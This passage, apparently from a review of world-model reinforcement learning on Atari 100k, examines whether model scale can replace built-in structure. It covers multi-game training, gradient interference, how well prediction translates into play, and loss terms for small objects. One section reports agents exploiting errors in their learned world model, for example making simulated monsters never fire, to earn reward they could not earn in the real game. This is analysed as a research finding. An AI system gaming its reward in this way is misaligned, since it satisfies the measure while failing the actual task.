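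When half the frames came from Assault, the loss on Amidar kept falling up to 48 layers and rose at 96, instead of jumping between 12 and 24. When half came from Gopher, the jump moved much less.

The Assault result is the best evidence in the paper that another game's data can limit overfitting. The total number of frames and the model sizes were unchanged, so dataset size cannot explain why overfitting started later. The model also trained on half as many frames of Amidar, which by itself should have made overfitting start earlier.

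The Gopher result makes the explanation less certain. Gopher also looks and behaves quite differently from Amidar, so if variety alone were enough, it should have helped about as much as Assault. Kim points out that Gopher is among the games where larger models do worse, while Assault is among those where they do better. But with only one game from each group, any other difference between the two could explain why Gopher helped less.

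A later jump also doesn't guarantee a lower loss. The mixture helps predict Amidar only if the best model trained on it has a lower loss on Amidar than the best model trained on 100,000 frames of Amidar. Having 50,000 fewer frames of Amidar could easily raise the loss more than the reduced overfitting lowers it.

### Why other games might act as a regulariser

A large transformer that memorises a ghost's unpredictable turn in Ms. Pac-Man must change its weights in ways that help only with that short sequence. When the training batches also contain 25 other games, those changes worsen the predictions for the other games, and later updates partly undo them. But updates from many games reinforce a change that helps the network predict where any moving object will be in the next frame.

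To see how strong this effect could be, suppose training on each game moves one weight by 1 in a direction that all games share, plus 3 in a direction that is random for each game. Averaged over 26 games, the shared part is still 1, but the typical random part shrinks from 3 to 3/√26, or about 0.6.

This explanation must be incomplete, because the three large unified models reached near-zero training loss and so eventually fit the peculiarities of each game. Training on other games would then have to influence which solution the model reaches among the many that fit the data, as regularisation does in the theory of double descent.

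Weight decay might also explain the unified result. In Baron and colleagues' formula for language models, the best weight decay falls as the amount of distinct data grows, with an exponent of 0.87. By that formula, 26 times as much data calls for a weight decay about 17 times weaker, other things being equal. A fixed value of 0.1 could therefore be too weak for one game and adequate for 26. This would not explain the Assault result, since the total amount of data there did not change.

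Under either explanation, these experiments don't support P2 in its original form, because the added data accounts for part of the result. They instead support the claim that adding parameters is less likely to do harm when the data are more varied. Testing P4 would require giving a specialised design the same access to the other 25 games, and it might benefit from them just as much.

### Interference in an agent that learns online

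Training one model on many games is harder online, where the data change as the policy improves. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with UniZero, an agent that uses a transformer world model to search possible futures before each move. A single UniZero model trained on eight Atari games at once learned Pong steadily, but its scores in Seaquest and Chopper Command rose and then collapsed. During the collapse, many more of the transformer's neurons became almost inactive and the latents grew much larger.

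Larger models had no trouble with Seaquest or Chopper Command in Kim's offline sweep, so the collapse probably comes more from learning several games online at once than from the dynamics of those two games.

Pu and colleagues blame conflicting gradients. Suppose the change to two weights that best helps Pong is (1, 0), and the change that best helps Seaquest is (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (0.4, 0.8). If we measure help by the dot product with each game's own best change, the sum helps each game by 0.4, whereas separate training would help each by 1. If Pong's contribution is three times as strong, the sum becomes (2.4, 0.8), which helps Pong by 2.4 and harms Seaquest by 0.8. A game with strong gradients can make the shared network worse at another game.

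Their remedy is an agent called ScaleZero, whose transformer uses a mixture of experts. In each layer, eight parallel networks replace the usual feed-forward network, and a small router sends each input to one of them, so different games can use different weights. A ninth network processes every input. In tests on eight games, this change gave the largest and most consistent gains. Telling the model which game it was playing made little lasting difference. A method for correcting conflicting gradients gave mixed results and made each training step about 40% slower.

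The results on all 26 games, in human-normalised scores, are less impressive:

| Agent | Parameters | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniZero, a separate model for each game | 44 million each | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| UniZero, one model for all games | 160 million | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| ScaleZero, one model for all games | 366 million | 0.39 | 0.16 |

Sharing one ordinary transformer across games lowered both the mean and median scores. The mixture of experts restored the mean but did not raise the median. Pu and colleagues attribute the low median mainly to a few games that are hard to explore, such as Private Eye. But a few low scores usually move a median very little, so the loss is probably more widespread.

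ScaleZero also has more than twice the parameters of the shared UniZero model, a different image encoder and a different way of normalising latents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mixture of experts. For any one input, ScaleZero's transformer uses about 56 million parameters, almost the same number as UniZero's, so the mixture of experts is partly a way to add parameters without much more computation. The mixture of experts is also a generic component that language models use. Testing an ordinary transformer with as many parameters as ScaleZero would help show whether the separation into experts matters or only the number of parameters.

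Pu and colleagues also derive limits on how much gradients can conflict in a mixture of experts. Early in training, when the router is still choosing more or less at random, the limit depends on the chance that at least two games share an expert:

1 − M! / ((M − K)! · M^K)

for K games and M experts. With two games and eight experts, this is 1/8. With eight games it is already 0.998, and with 26 games some must share. So if the experts reduce conflict among all 26 games, they must do it later, after the router has learned to keep games apart.

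ScaleZero's mean score of 0.39 matches its own single-game baseline, but that baseline is weak. Simulus has a published mean of 1.65 and DreamerV3 one of 1.12. Part of the gap may come from a harder version of the games, in which the emulator repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. Even so, the result falls far short of showing that one shared model can equal the best specialised agents. Training the shared model also took more compute, about six days on eight graphics processors, or 48 processor-days, compared with about eight processor-days for the 26 separate models.

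### What size adds when data are plentiful

Earlier work on many games used far more data than Atari 100k allows. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) trained transformers of up to 200 million parameters, each on recordings of 41 Atari games, with 100 million steps per game, a thousand times the Atari 100k limit. Performance improved with size, and the largest model reached an IQM of 126% of human level, but agents trained on one game each still did better. The model predicts actions, rewards and future returns but not frames, so it is a policy and not a world model.

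Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining*, added the prediction of frames. In their agent, JOWA, one transformer serves as the world model and also estimates the value of each action. It learned from 15 games with 10 million transitions each, about 6 billion tokens in total. When choosing a move, JOWA can also plan by looking two steps ahead in its world model. Its IQM rose with size, but by how much depended on planning:

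| Parameters | IQM without planning | IQM with planning |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 0.271 | 0.371 |
| 70 million | 0.451 | 0.476 |
| 150 million | 0.508 | 0.789 |

Increasing the model from 70 million to 150 million parameters added 0.31 with planning but only 0.06 without it, so most of the largest model's benefit appeared only when the agent used it to search ahead.

Some games went against the trend. In Centipede, the smallest model scored 5,669 and the largest 4,677. Cheng and colleagues say they know of no case where a larger model or longer training fixes this, and suspect a general problem with learning from recordings. These are game scores, not prediction losses, so they don't directly contradict Kim's result. But they show that training on 15 games with a hundred times the Atari 100k data is not enough to make a larger model better at every game.

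Predicting frames also seems to have made JOWA's training more stable. In tests on six games with the 40-million-parameter model, dropping the world-model loss cut the IQM from 1.12 to 0.66. But training on imagined play, the usual reason to have a world model, cut it to 0.46. Cheng and colleagues suggest that prediction errors accumulated over the imagined steps and that the training method penalised unfamiliar actions too heavily.

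JOWA also separates the effect of size from that of borrowed data. Cheng and colleagues gave the pretrained models 5,000 transitions of expert play from each of five new games, a twentieth of the Atari 100k limit. They scored the models relative to DQN, the agent that had produced the recordings. The pretrained 150-million-parameter model reached an IQM of 0.647, while the same network without pretraining reached 0.181, despite ten times as many updates on the new games. Because the two networks were the same size, the difference comes from the 150 million transitions of other games used in pretraining. Size still mattered after pretraining, as the pretrained 40-million-parameter model reached 0.498.

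Training on more varied environments does not guarantee that larger models will keep improving. In *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, Kulak (2026) trained transformers on 9.3 billion transitions from about 3,000 environments, including robots, trading simulations and video games. These models are also policies, and they learn to imitate agents trained separately on each environment. The share of environments where a model reached at least 80% of the original agent's performance rose substantially between 32 million and 308 million parameters but hardly changed at 736 million.

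The largest model trained with a batch size of 384 instead of 1,024 because of memory limits, so the plateau may reflect the training settings as much as model size. The plateau is still a little surprising, because Kulak tested the models on the environments they had trained on, where extra capacity for memorising should help.

### Borrowing weights instead of recordings

A researcher can also borrow data in the form of trained weights. People often call both architectures and weights "off the shelf", but an architecture alone starts with random weights, while off-the-shelf weights come from training on someone else's data. Kim's model uses both, with a transformer trained from scratch and an encoder whose loss uses the pretrained VGG16. Replacing random weights with pretrained ones adds no parameters, so any benefit comes from the outside data and not from scale alone.

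The benefit of pretraining visual encoders has been hard to find. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared several pretrained encoders on difficult control tasks. Agents with these encoders needed as much data as agents that learned their encoders from scratch, and they performed no better in unfamiliar conditions. This was unexpected because pretrained encoders had helped agents without world models. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about how well such encoders generalise. However, generalising to new conditions matters less on Atari 100k, because each game looks the same in training and testing.

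Pu and colleagues tried DINOv2, a large image encoder trained on natural pictures, on Atari with its weights fixed. It gave no consistent improvement over an encoder trained from scratch, and they suspect this is because Atari frames look too little like photographs. Another possible reason is that a world model already gets a lot of visual training from predicting every frame, so it has less to gain from a pretrained encoder than an agent that learns only from rewards. This result doesn't show whether VGG16 helped Kim, who used it to judge reconstructions and not as the encoder.

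In Kulak's preliminary experiments, starting a policy from a language model's weights brought no measurable improvement either. JOWA's pretraining helped a great deal, but it used other Atari games. So far, borrowed weights have worked best when they came from data similar to the new task.

Large language models can learn new games quickly when they write the world model as a program. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) introduced a system that lets a language model do this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid puzzles that come without rules or stated goals. The program predicts what each action will do, and the agent can check it against past moves, correct it and search it for a plan. In the July 2026 tests with Claude Opus 4.8, this raised the score, which rewards finishing levels in few actions, from 79.07 to 88.49 out of 100. Accurate prediction was not enough by itself. A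 version that automatically repaired its program predicted 88% of the tested transitions correctly but scored 83.07, while the best version predicted only 16% correctly. In the latest tests, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 100 on the 25 public games with 6,626 actions, about 265 per game, for about $31. All four current models average at least 98.68 even without a program, so most of the score comes from pretraining, and for the GPT-6.2 models the program mainly saves actions. Writing the model as a program is still a strong inductive bias, because a short program can express an exact rule after a few examples, which suits deterministic puzzles with only 16 colours. Tycho is evidence for combining very large pretrained models with structured world models, but it doesn't show that a larger transformer trained from scratch could learn an Atari game from two hours of play.

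## Whether better prediction gives better play

The size sweeps measured how well a transformer predicts the next latent, but Atari 100k ranks agents by game score. The argument that scale can replace architectural inductive biases therefore depends on P3, the premise that lower held-out error gives better play.

### Small errors that decide a game

Suppose a Pong frame has 64 by 64 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. The ball covers four of the 4,096 pixels and differs from the background by 0.5. One world model reproduces the background perfectly but leaves out the ball. Its squared error is 0.25 on each of the four ball pixels, which averages to 0.00024 over the frame. A second model draws the ball perfectly but gets every other pixel wrong by 0.02, which a viewer would barely notice. Its average squared error is 0.0004. The first model has the lower loss, but no policy could learn to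 play Pong in it.

The problem disappears if the loss gets low enough. In this frame, any model with an error below 0.00024 must draw at least part of the ball. Kim's loss compares latents instead of pixels, but Kim does not report how much of the remaining error comes from objects that matter for play.

Kaiser and colleagues encountered this problem with SimPLe and addressed it by clipping the loss. Once their model gave a pixel's correct value a probability above 97%, that pixel no longer affected training. Background pixels reach this level early, so the rest of training focuses on harder pixels such as the ball's. The researchers found clipping crucial, and a generic design could use it too because it requires no knowledge of Pong. Even so, their most common failure involved tiny but important objects, such as the bullets in Atlantis and Battlezone, which tended to disappear.

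Some obvious prediction errors did little harm. In SimPLe's simulated Pong, the ball sometimes split in two, and its simulated Kung Fu Master had the wrong number of opponents, but the policies still learned to play.

*Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024), which introduced DIAMOND, compares it with IRIS, both trained on the same 100,000 frames of expert play. Objects in IRIS's imagined sequences sometimes changed from one frame to the next, which did not happen with DIAMOND. Such errors may affect only a few pixels, but a policy will learn the wrong behaviour if those pixels distinguish a reward from an enemy.

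Errors also accumulate over a rollout. If a model gets the ball's vertical speed wrong by a tenth of a pixel per step, its next frame is almost perfect, but after 40 steps the ball is four pixels off, which can turn a hit into a miss. In Pong, SimPLe's average score was 5.2 with imagined rollouts of 50 steps and −13.9 with rollouts of 100. Shorter rollouts were not always better, since 25 steps gave −1.0. Scores also varied a lot among the five runs of each version.

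### Policies that exploit the model

Reinforcement learning inside a model favors any behavior that earns reward there, including behavior that exploits the model's mistakes. In Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom task, the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. Some policies learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from ever firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed.

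Ha and Schmidhuber could make this harder by raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model samples the next latent. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned.

| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

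At the lowest temperature, the monsters never fired. The policy got an almost perfect score in the model but did worse in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. The best policy came from a model deliberately made noisier than the one training produced, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of P3.

*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) explains why the more accurate of two models can give the worse policy. An agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or it may behave in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one.

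In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They compared each model's predictive accuracy with the reward it led to. More accurate models tended to lead to more reward when they measured accuracy on expert play, but they found no clear trend when they measured it on data from the whole range of possible states.

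They then took a good cartpole model and adjusted only its last layer, searching for changes that lowered the reward without making its predictions less accurate. Reward fell from 176 to 98, while accuracy on held-out data improved slightly. This shows that a good loss cannot guarantee good control, but because the search was deliberate, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. A later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), concludes that predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of an agent's actions.

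Kim's recordings are mostly of skilled play, the kind of data on which Lambert and colleagues found the closest link between prediction accuracy and reward.

### Policies trained inside Kim's models

Kim trained PPO policies entirely inside frozen single-game models, then tested them in the real games. Each policy had the same network and learning rate as the expert that had supplied the recording, and trained for the same total number of steps, up to about 100 million.

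The policies had a median score of 0.770 and a mean of 0.749 across the 26 games, on a scale where random play is 0 and the expert is 1. They beat the expert in Amidar, Gopher and Seaquest. Amidar and Gopher are among the six games in which very deep models predicted worse, so a policy can still learn to play such a game well in a model of a suitable size. The policies could also have beaten the expert in these games because the expert was weak.

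These scores also depend on separate networks, which Kim trained to predict the reward and the end of the episode from recent latents, recent rewards and the latest action. Within each game, Kim used the same networks with every transformer, so any difference in play came from the predicted dynamics. But the test doesn't measure how well the transformer itself predicts rewards.

Kim chose the reward predictor with the highest precision, which is the share of predicted rewards that are real. A policy can exploit a false reward repeatedly, whereas a missed reward only slows learning. Suppose a stretch of play contains ten rewards. One predictor identifies all ten but adds five false ones, giving it a precision of 0.67. A second identifies only six but adds no false ones, giving it a precision of 1, so Kim would choose the second.

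Across the 26 games, policies tended to do better where the reward predictor was more accurate, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.414. (Kim measured accuracy here by the F₁ score, which also counts missed rewards and would favour the first predictor in the example, by 0.80 to 0.75.) Kim takes the correlation as a sign that poor reward prediction often limited the policy. That may be right, but with only 26 games the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.7. The correlation may also arise because some games are hard for both the reward predictor and the policy.

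For the median of 0.770, Kim used what the paper calls the best-performing individual model for each game, rather than one large model size throughout. The paper doesn't list the depths or explain exactly how they were chosen. If real game scores influenced the choice, the median is somewhat inflated.

A check on four games, with 16 trials for each model, compared a selected depth with another depth:

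| Game | Selected depth | Other depth | Better play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 12 layers | 48 layers | Selected |
| Q*bert | 12 layers | 24 layers | Selected |
| Demon Attack | 48 layers | 24 layers | Selected |
| Kung Fu Master | 8 layers | 4 layers | No clear difference |

In the first three games, the selected model had a lower held-out loss and led to significantly better play. In Kung Fu Master, depth hardly affected either the loss or play. This is the most direct evidence for P3 on Atari, because only the transformer's depth changed within each game.

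This evidence is also narrow because it covers only two depths of one design in each of four games. In Amidar and Q*bert, the smaller model was better, so these games support the link between prediction and play but are evidence against simply making the model larger. Kim did not train any policies in the unified model.

### Strong agents with weak world models

An agent can play well without a world model that predicts well. Lu and colleagues reproduced five specialised agents in Pong and froze their final world models. Inside each frozen model, they trained a policy from scratch using the agent's own learning procedure, then tested it in 20 real episodes. They repeated this on the other 25 games for every agent except DIAMOND, which would have needed about 17 days per game.

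The table gives the results. The means are human-normalised and follow from the scores that Lu and colleagues list for each game.

| Agent | World-model parameters | Pong, original policy | Pong, new policy | 26-game mean, original | 26-game mean, new | Games where the new policy did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 223 million | −5.5 | −20.9 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 23 |
| DIAMOND | 10 million | 19.7 | −9.6 | – | – | – |
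| TWISTER | 41 million | 17.7 | −13.3 | 1.41 | 0.53 | 22 |
| Simulus | 17 million | 20.8 | −11.6 | 1.73 | 1.29 | 22 |
| STORM | 12 million | 18.7 | −21.0 | 1.03 | −0.14 | 26 |

In Pong, the scores of four of the five agents fell by about 30 points or more. DreamerV3's score fell less only because its original policy was already losing most rallies.

Lu and colleagues also paired each frozen model with an independent policy trained in the real game and examined the imagined frames. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's model and reversed direction for no reason in Simulus's. The paddle did not respond properly to actions in STORM's model, and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's, although DIAMOND is known for visual detail. In TWISTER's model, the ball interacted with the paddle in impossible ways. The imagined frames looked consistent when the models were paired with their agents' original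 policies.

The main weakness of the study is that Lu and colleagues trained each agent, and each new policy, only once. Testing in 20 episodes shows how much one policy's score varies, but not how much the score would differ after a second training run. A 30-point drop in four agents is unlikely to be chance, but small differences in single games, such as Simulus's fall from 31.6 to 30.8 in Freeway, could be.

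The failures also seem to be of different kinds. STORM's new policies did worse than random play in 21 of the 26 games and scored zero in 13. Random play earns more than 10,000 points in Crazy Climber, so the policy had probably settled on a few useless actions. This could easily happen in a model that does not respond to actions, because every action would seem equally good.

Simulus's model is better than its Pong result suggests. The new policies' mean score was three quarters of the original, and they came close to the original scores in Breakout and Road Runner. But the median fell from 0.75 to 0.26, so a few high-scoring games account for much of the mean.

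The version of DreamerV3 in this test has more parameters than the other four world models combined, yet its frozen model produced one of the two worst Pong policies. The models differ too much in design to isolate the effect of size, but a large world model isn't enough to ensure good play.

Kim's plain models look like much better simulators than these, but Kim had recordings of skilled play, an encoder trained on all 26 games and a separate reward network. A fair comparison would require training the designs on the same recordings and using the same reinforcement learning method inside each.

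The gap matters for P4 because a specialised agent's published score measures how well the whole training loop works. A generic model could predict as well as the specialised one and still be part of a weaker agent.

### Models that work near the current policy

Lu and colleagues suggest that an online agent doesn't need a reliable simulator, because its world model may act as a local data augmentor. The model would produce variations on what the current policy does, and new real play would keep correcting it. Such a model could help the policy make its next small improvement without being accurate enough to train a new policy from scratch.

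*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) supports part of this account. The paper studied MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model of rewards and values, on two control tasks and Breakout. The model's estimates got worse as the policy being evaluated differed more from the one that had collected the data. MuZero's search reduces the effect of these errors by favouring actions to which its policy gives high probability, because the model is more accurate for those actions.

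In ScienceWorld, a text environment, *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) compares a fixed world model with one that kept training. As the policy changed, the share of responses predicted exactly fell from 81% to 68% for the fixed model but stayed between 84% and 86% for the updated one. The updated model also predicted about three quarters of the steps that ended an episode, compared with about half for the fixed model.

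To test the explanation in Pong, Lu and colleagues stopped updating each world model partway through training, while the policy kept playing the real game and training inside the frozen model. All runs lasted 1.5 times the normal training length, and the percentages below are relative to that normal length.

| When updating stopped | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
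| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| At 50% | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
| At 75% | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| At 100% | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

If constant updating explained the whole gap, freezing the model would hurt every agent, and freezing it earlier would hurt more. Freezing did hurt DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER, but Simulus improved, and DIAMOND did worst when its model was frozen latest. Lu and colleagues therefore describe the support for this explanation as partial.

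The last row can be compared with the earlier test. With a STORM model frozen at the normal end of training, the existing policy went on to score 20.0, while a new policy trained from scratch scored −21.0. For Simulus, the scores were 18.9 and −11.6. The existing policy probably stayed close to situations the model had learned well, whereas a new policy makes moves that lead elsewhere. If so, much of the gap comes from where the policy starts, and only part of it comes from updating the model.

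In simpler environments, a frozen world model can be enough to train a good policy. *Neural Motion Simulator* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents MoSim, a world model for simulated robots. It receives joint positions and velocities instead of images, and its network follows the general form of the equations for rigid bodies. On Reacher, a task with a jointed arm, MoSim's average squared prediction error over 100 steps was 0.0009, compared with 0.0988 for DreamerV3, even though DreamerV3 was given five real steps first. On three control tasks, policies trained entirely inside MoSim scored nearly as well as policies trained in the real environment.

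Better prediction can give better play when the model is accurate over long stretches and the policy stays within what the model has learned. Part of MoSim's accuracy came from built-in structure. Hao and colleagues found that its predictions got considerably worse without that structure.

### Does the model know where the ball is?

A world model could fail at Pong because it doesn't encode the ball's position, or because it encodes the position but predicts the ball's movement badly. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, tested whether IRIS and DIAMOND encode the position. The method, called probing, trains a linear formula to estimate the ball's position from the model's internal activity. The formula's accuracy is measured by R², which is 1 if the estimates are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

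In Pong, the best layers reached an R² of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. In Breakout, the R² for the ball's horizontal position was 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND, but for its vertical position it was only 0.58 and 0.57. Both models encoded the player's paddle almost perfectly.

If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere along an axis, even an R² of 0.97 leaves a typical error of about 5% of the axis, and an R² of 0.58 leaves about 19%. Some of that error may come from the linear formula, since replacing it with a small neural network raised the R² for IRIS in Pong to 0.995. But the same change raised the vertical R² in Breakout by only 0.01.

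Zhang then changed IRIS's internal activity along the directions the formula had found. Larger changes had larger effects on its predictions, which Zhang takes as evidence that the model uses this information. The evidence is fairly weak, because a larger change in almost any direction would probably have a larger effect, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Changes to the paddle's position affected the predictions about 16 times as much as changes to the ball's.

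The probes also measure the encoder more than the dynamics. A probe on IRIS's image encoder alone predicted the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of 0.83, and adding the transformer raised this by only 0.02. Zhang probed single frames, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models represent the ball's speed or how it bounces. The results are therefore compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, because a model can represent the ball's current position and still predict that it will move in the wrong direction.

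### Giving the ball more weight

Lu and colleagues tried to improve the frozen models by adding a loss for the ball alone. They call the method Concept-Guided Spatial Regularization (CGSReg). An image-segmentation model called SAM2 first marks the ball in every recorded frame, with the help of a few frames that a person has labelled. The extra loss is

L_ball = Σ m_p (x_p − x̂_p)² / max(1, Σ m_p)

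where x_p is the true value of pixel p, x̂_p is the prediction, and m_p is 1 if the pixel belongs to the ball and 0 otherwise. The denominator makes this the average error over the ball, however small the ball is, and prevents division by zero when no ball is visible. The world model then trains on

L = L_img + λ · L_ball + L_other

where L_img is the usual image loss, L_other covers rewards and dynamics, and λ sets the weight of the ball.

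In the example of the model that leaves out the ball, L_ball is 0.25. With λ at 0.1, this raises the model's loss from 0.00024 to about 0.025, which is about 100 times as large.

To test the method, Lu and colleagues trained all five world models on the same recording of 100,000 Pong steps from their DIAMOND agent. They trained each model three times with the extra loss and three times without it. They then froze each model and trained a new policy on the images it generated, using the same reinforcement learning method every time.

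| World model | Pong score without the ball loss | With the ball loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 | 5.8 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 | 8.6 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 | 12.0 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 | 11.7 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0 |

Both versions of each model were trained on the same data for the same number of updates, so the gains show that added structure can help when data are fixed. CGSReg is specialised, because someone has to know that the ball matters and show the system what it looks like. It did not help STORM, whose main problem was its response to actions, and no policy came near the maximum score of 21. Lu and colleagues cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* and hope that more general methods will eventually find the important objects themselves.

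The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Lu and colleagues tried three values of λ for each model, reported the one with the best real Pong score, and measured the gain on the same runs they used to choose it. The wrong value could also make play worse. With λ at 1, DIAMOND scored −20.8, far below its score without the ball loss. TWISTER's scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points across three runs.

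On a second recording, from the STORM agent, the best value of λ still helped the same four models, but by only 1.8 to 4.6 points. The choice of recording could matter more than the ball loss. Without that loss, Simulus scored −16.8 when trained on DIAMOND's recording and 1.0 when trained on STORM's, a difference of nearly 18 points, although the recordings were the same length.

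## Scaling agents that already contain built-in structure

The extra loss for the ball improved four of the five world models that Lu and colleagues tested, but they tested each model at only one size, so their results don't show whether a much larger model would still need the extra loss. P4 depends on this, because the specialised design can also be scaled up.

### Substitutes and complements

Let S(N) be the score of a generic model with N parameters, and S*(N) the score of the same model with added structure. The gain from structure at that size is

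G(N) = S*(N) − S(N)

Size and structure are substitutes if G shrinks as N grows, and complements if G grows with N, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. If G stays the same, the two gains add up. The table illustrates the first two cases with invented scores.

| | Small model | Large model (substitutes) | Large model (complements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Specialised | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
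| Gain from structure | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

In both cases, the large generic model scores 0.65 and the small specialised one scores 0.60. In the first case, size has nearly replaced structure, but in the second, the large model scores 0.30 lower than it would with the structure. A researcher who compared only the large generic model with the small specialised one might conclude that size had replaced structure in both cases.

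A size sweep of a specialised agent fills in only the row for specialised models. Suppose the gain from size is 0.35, as in the complements column. Without the generic row, nobody can tell whether structure helped the agent use its extra parameters or whether any model would have gained as much.

Whether structure helps large models more than small ones also depends on how the gain is measured. If structure raises a small model's score from 0.20 to 0.30 and a large one's from 0.60 to 0.75, the absolute gain grows from 0.10 to 0.15, but the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.25. Some games cap the score. In Pong, no agent can exceed 1.18, so once a generic model gets close to that, structure can barely raise the score. Size and structure will then look like substitutes in Pong even if they are complements in harder games.

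### DreamerV3 from 12 million to 400 million parameters

The best-known size sweep of a world-model agent is by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. They trained DreamerV3 at six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on Crafter, the survival game on which Craftax-classic is modelled, and on one task from DMLab, a collection of 3D environments. Each increase in size gave a higher final score, and larger models needed less interaction to learn the task. The researchers kept the learning rate, batch size and other training settings the same at every size.

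This result is more encouraging than Kim's, but the two sweeps differ. Kim only added layers to the transformer. DreamerV3 keeps the same number of layers and becomes wider throughout, including in its encoder, recurrent network and policy, so any of these could be responsible for the gain. DreamerV3 also learns online, so a larger model that plays better will collect different data, whereas Kim's models all trained on the same recording.

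The sweep did not include Atari 100k, which Hafner and colleagues ran only with the 200-million-parameter model. That model had a mean score of 1.25 and a median of 0.49. On two suites of simulated control tasks, they found that the 12-million-parameter model did as well as the 200-million-parameter one, so they used the smaller model. Even within this paper, the benefit of a larger model depends heavily on the environment.

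Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data*, enlarged DreamerV3 to match the 280 million parameters of their own agent's world model, so that they could compare the two fairly on control tasks. The larger DreamerV3 did better than the standard one on Walker Run, in which a two-legged figure has to run, but worse on Quadruped Walk. With two tasks and three runs of each, chance could explain part of this.

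The agent beat DreamerV3 at both sizes. Both use the same type of recurrent world model, but for these tasks the agent pretrains its model on 10,000 recorded trajectories of simulated robots and keeps using relevant recordings while it learns the new task. At equal size, its advantage over DreamerV3 therefore comes from the extra data and how it uses them.

DreamerV3 also shows that a better generic objective can remove the need for specialised choices. Part of its training makes latents easier to predict, which discourages the encoder from keeping fine detail. According to Hafner and colleagues, this pressure needs to be strong for three-dimensional scenes, where much of the detail is irrelevant to control, and weak for games with static backgrounds, where a few pixels may decide the outcome. Designers of earlier world models had to set the strength for each type of environment.

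DreamerV3 applies the pressure at a small fixed strength and switches it off whenever the mismatch between the predicted and encoded latents falls below 1 nat. This lets one setting work across all the environments. In a separate test on 14 tasks, removing this part of the objective hurt performance more than removing any of the agent's other stabilising techniques. The test probably used a large model, since the paper's default size is 200 million parameters. If so, the right objective still helped considerably at that size.

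### A contrast in size and a contrast in architecture

A more direct comparison on Atari 100k comes from Wang, Dusparic and colleagues (2024), in *Drama*. Their agent, also called Drama, keeps track of the past with Mamba-2, a type of state space model. In simplified form, it works as follows:

H_t = a_t H_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_tᵀ H_t

Here x is the current input (the latent and the action), H is a running memory, and y is the output. The retention network in Simulus is similar, but its memory always fades at the same rate. In Mamba-2, a, B and C depend on the input, so the network can keep a memory for a long time and clear it when an episode ends.

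Wang and colleagues compared Drama with a small DreamerV3 on all 26 games. The table adds the published scores of the full-size DreamerV3.

| Agent | Parameters | Mean | Median | Source of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, small | 12 million | 0.37 | 0.07 | Wang and colleagues |
| Drama | 10 million | 1.05 | 0.27 | Wang and colleagues |
| Drama, uniform sampling | 10 million | 0.80 | 0.28 | Wang and colleagues |
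| DreamerV3, full size | 200 million | 1.25 | 0.49 | Hafner and colleagues |

At face value, making DreamerV3 about 17 times larger raises its mean by 0.88, while switching to Drama at roughly the same small size raises the mean by 0.68. Switching raises the median about half as much as the added size does. Both comparisons have serious confounds.

Drama favours starting imagined play from recorded moments that its world model has already trained on often. With uniform sampling instead, its mean falls to 0.80, so this method accounts for 0.25 of the 0.68 gap. Drama also builds on STORM's code, so its encoder and training settings differ from DreamerV3's. The remaining 0.43 is the combined effect of the other differences.

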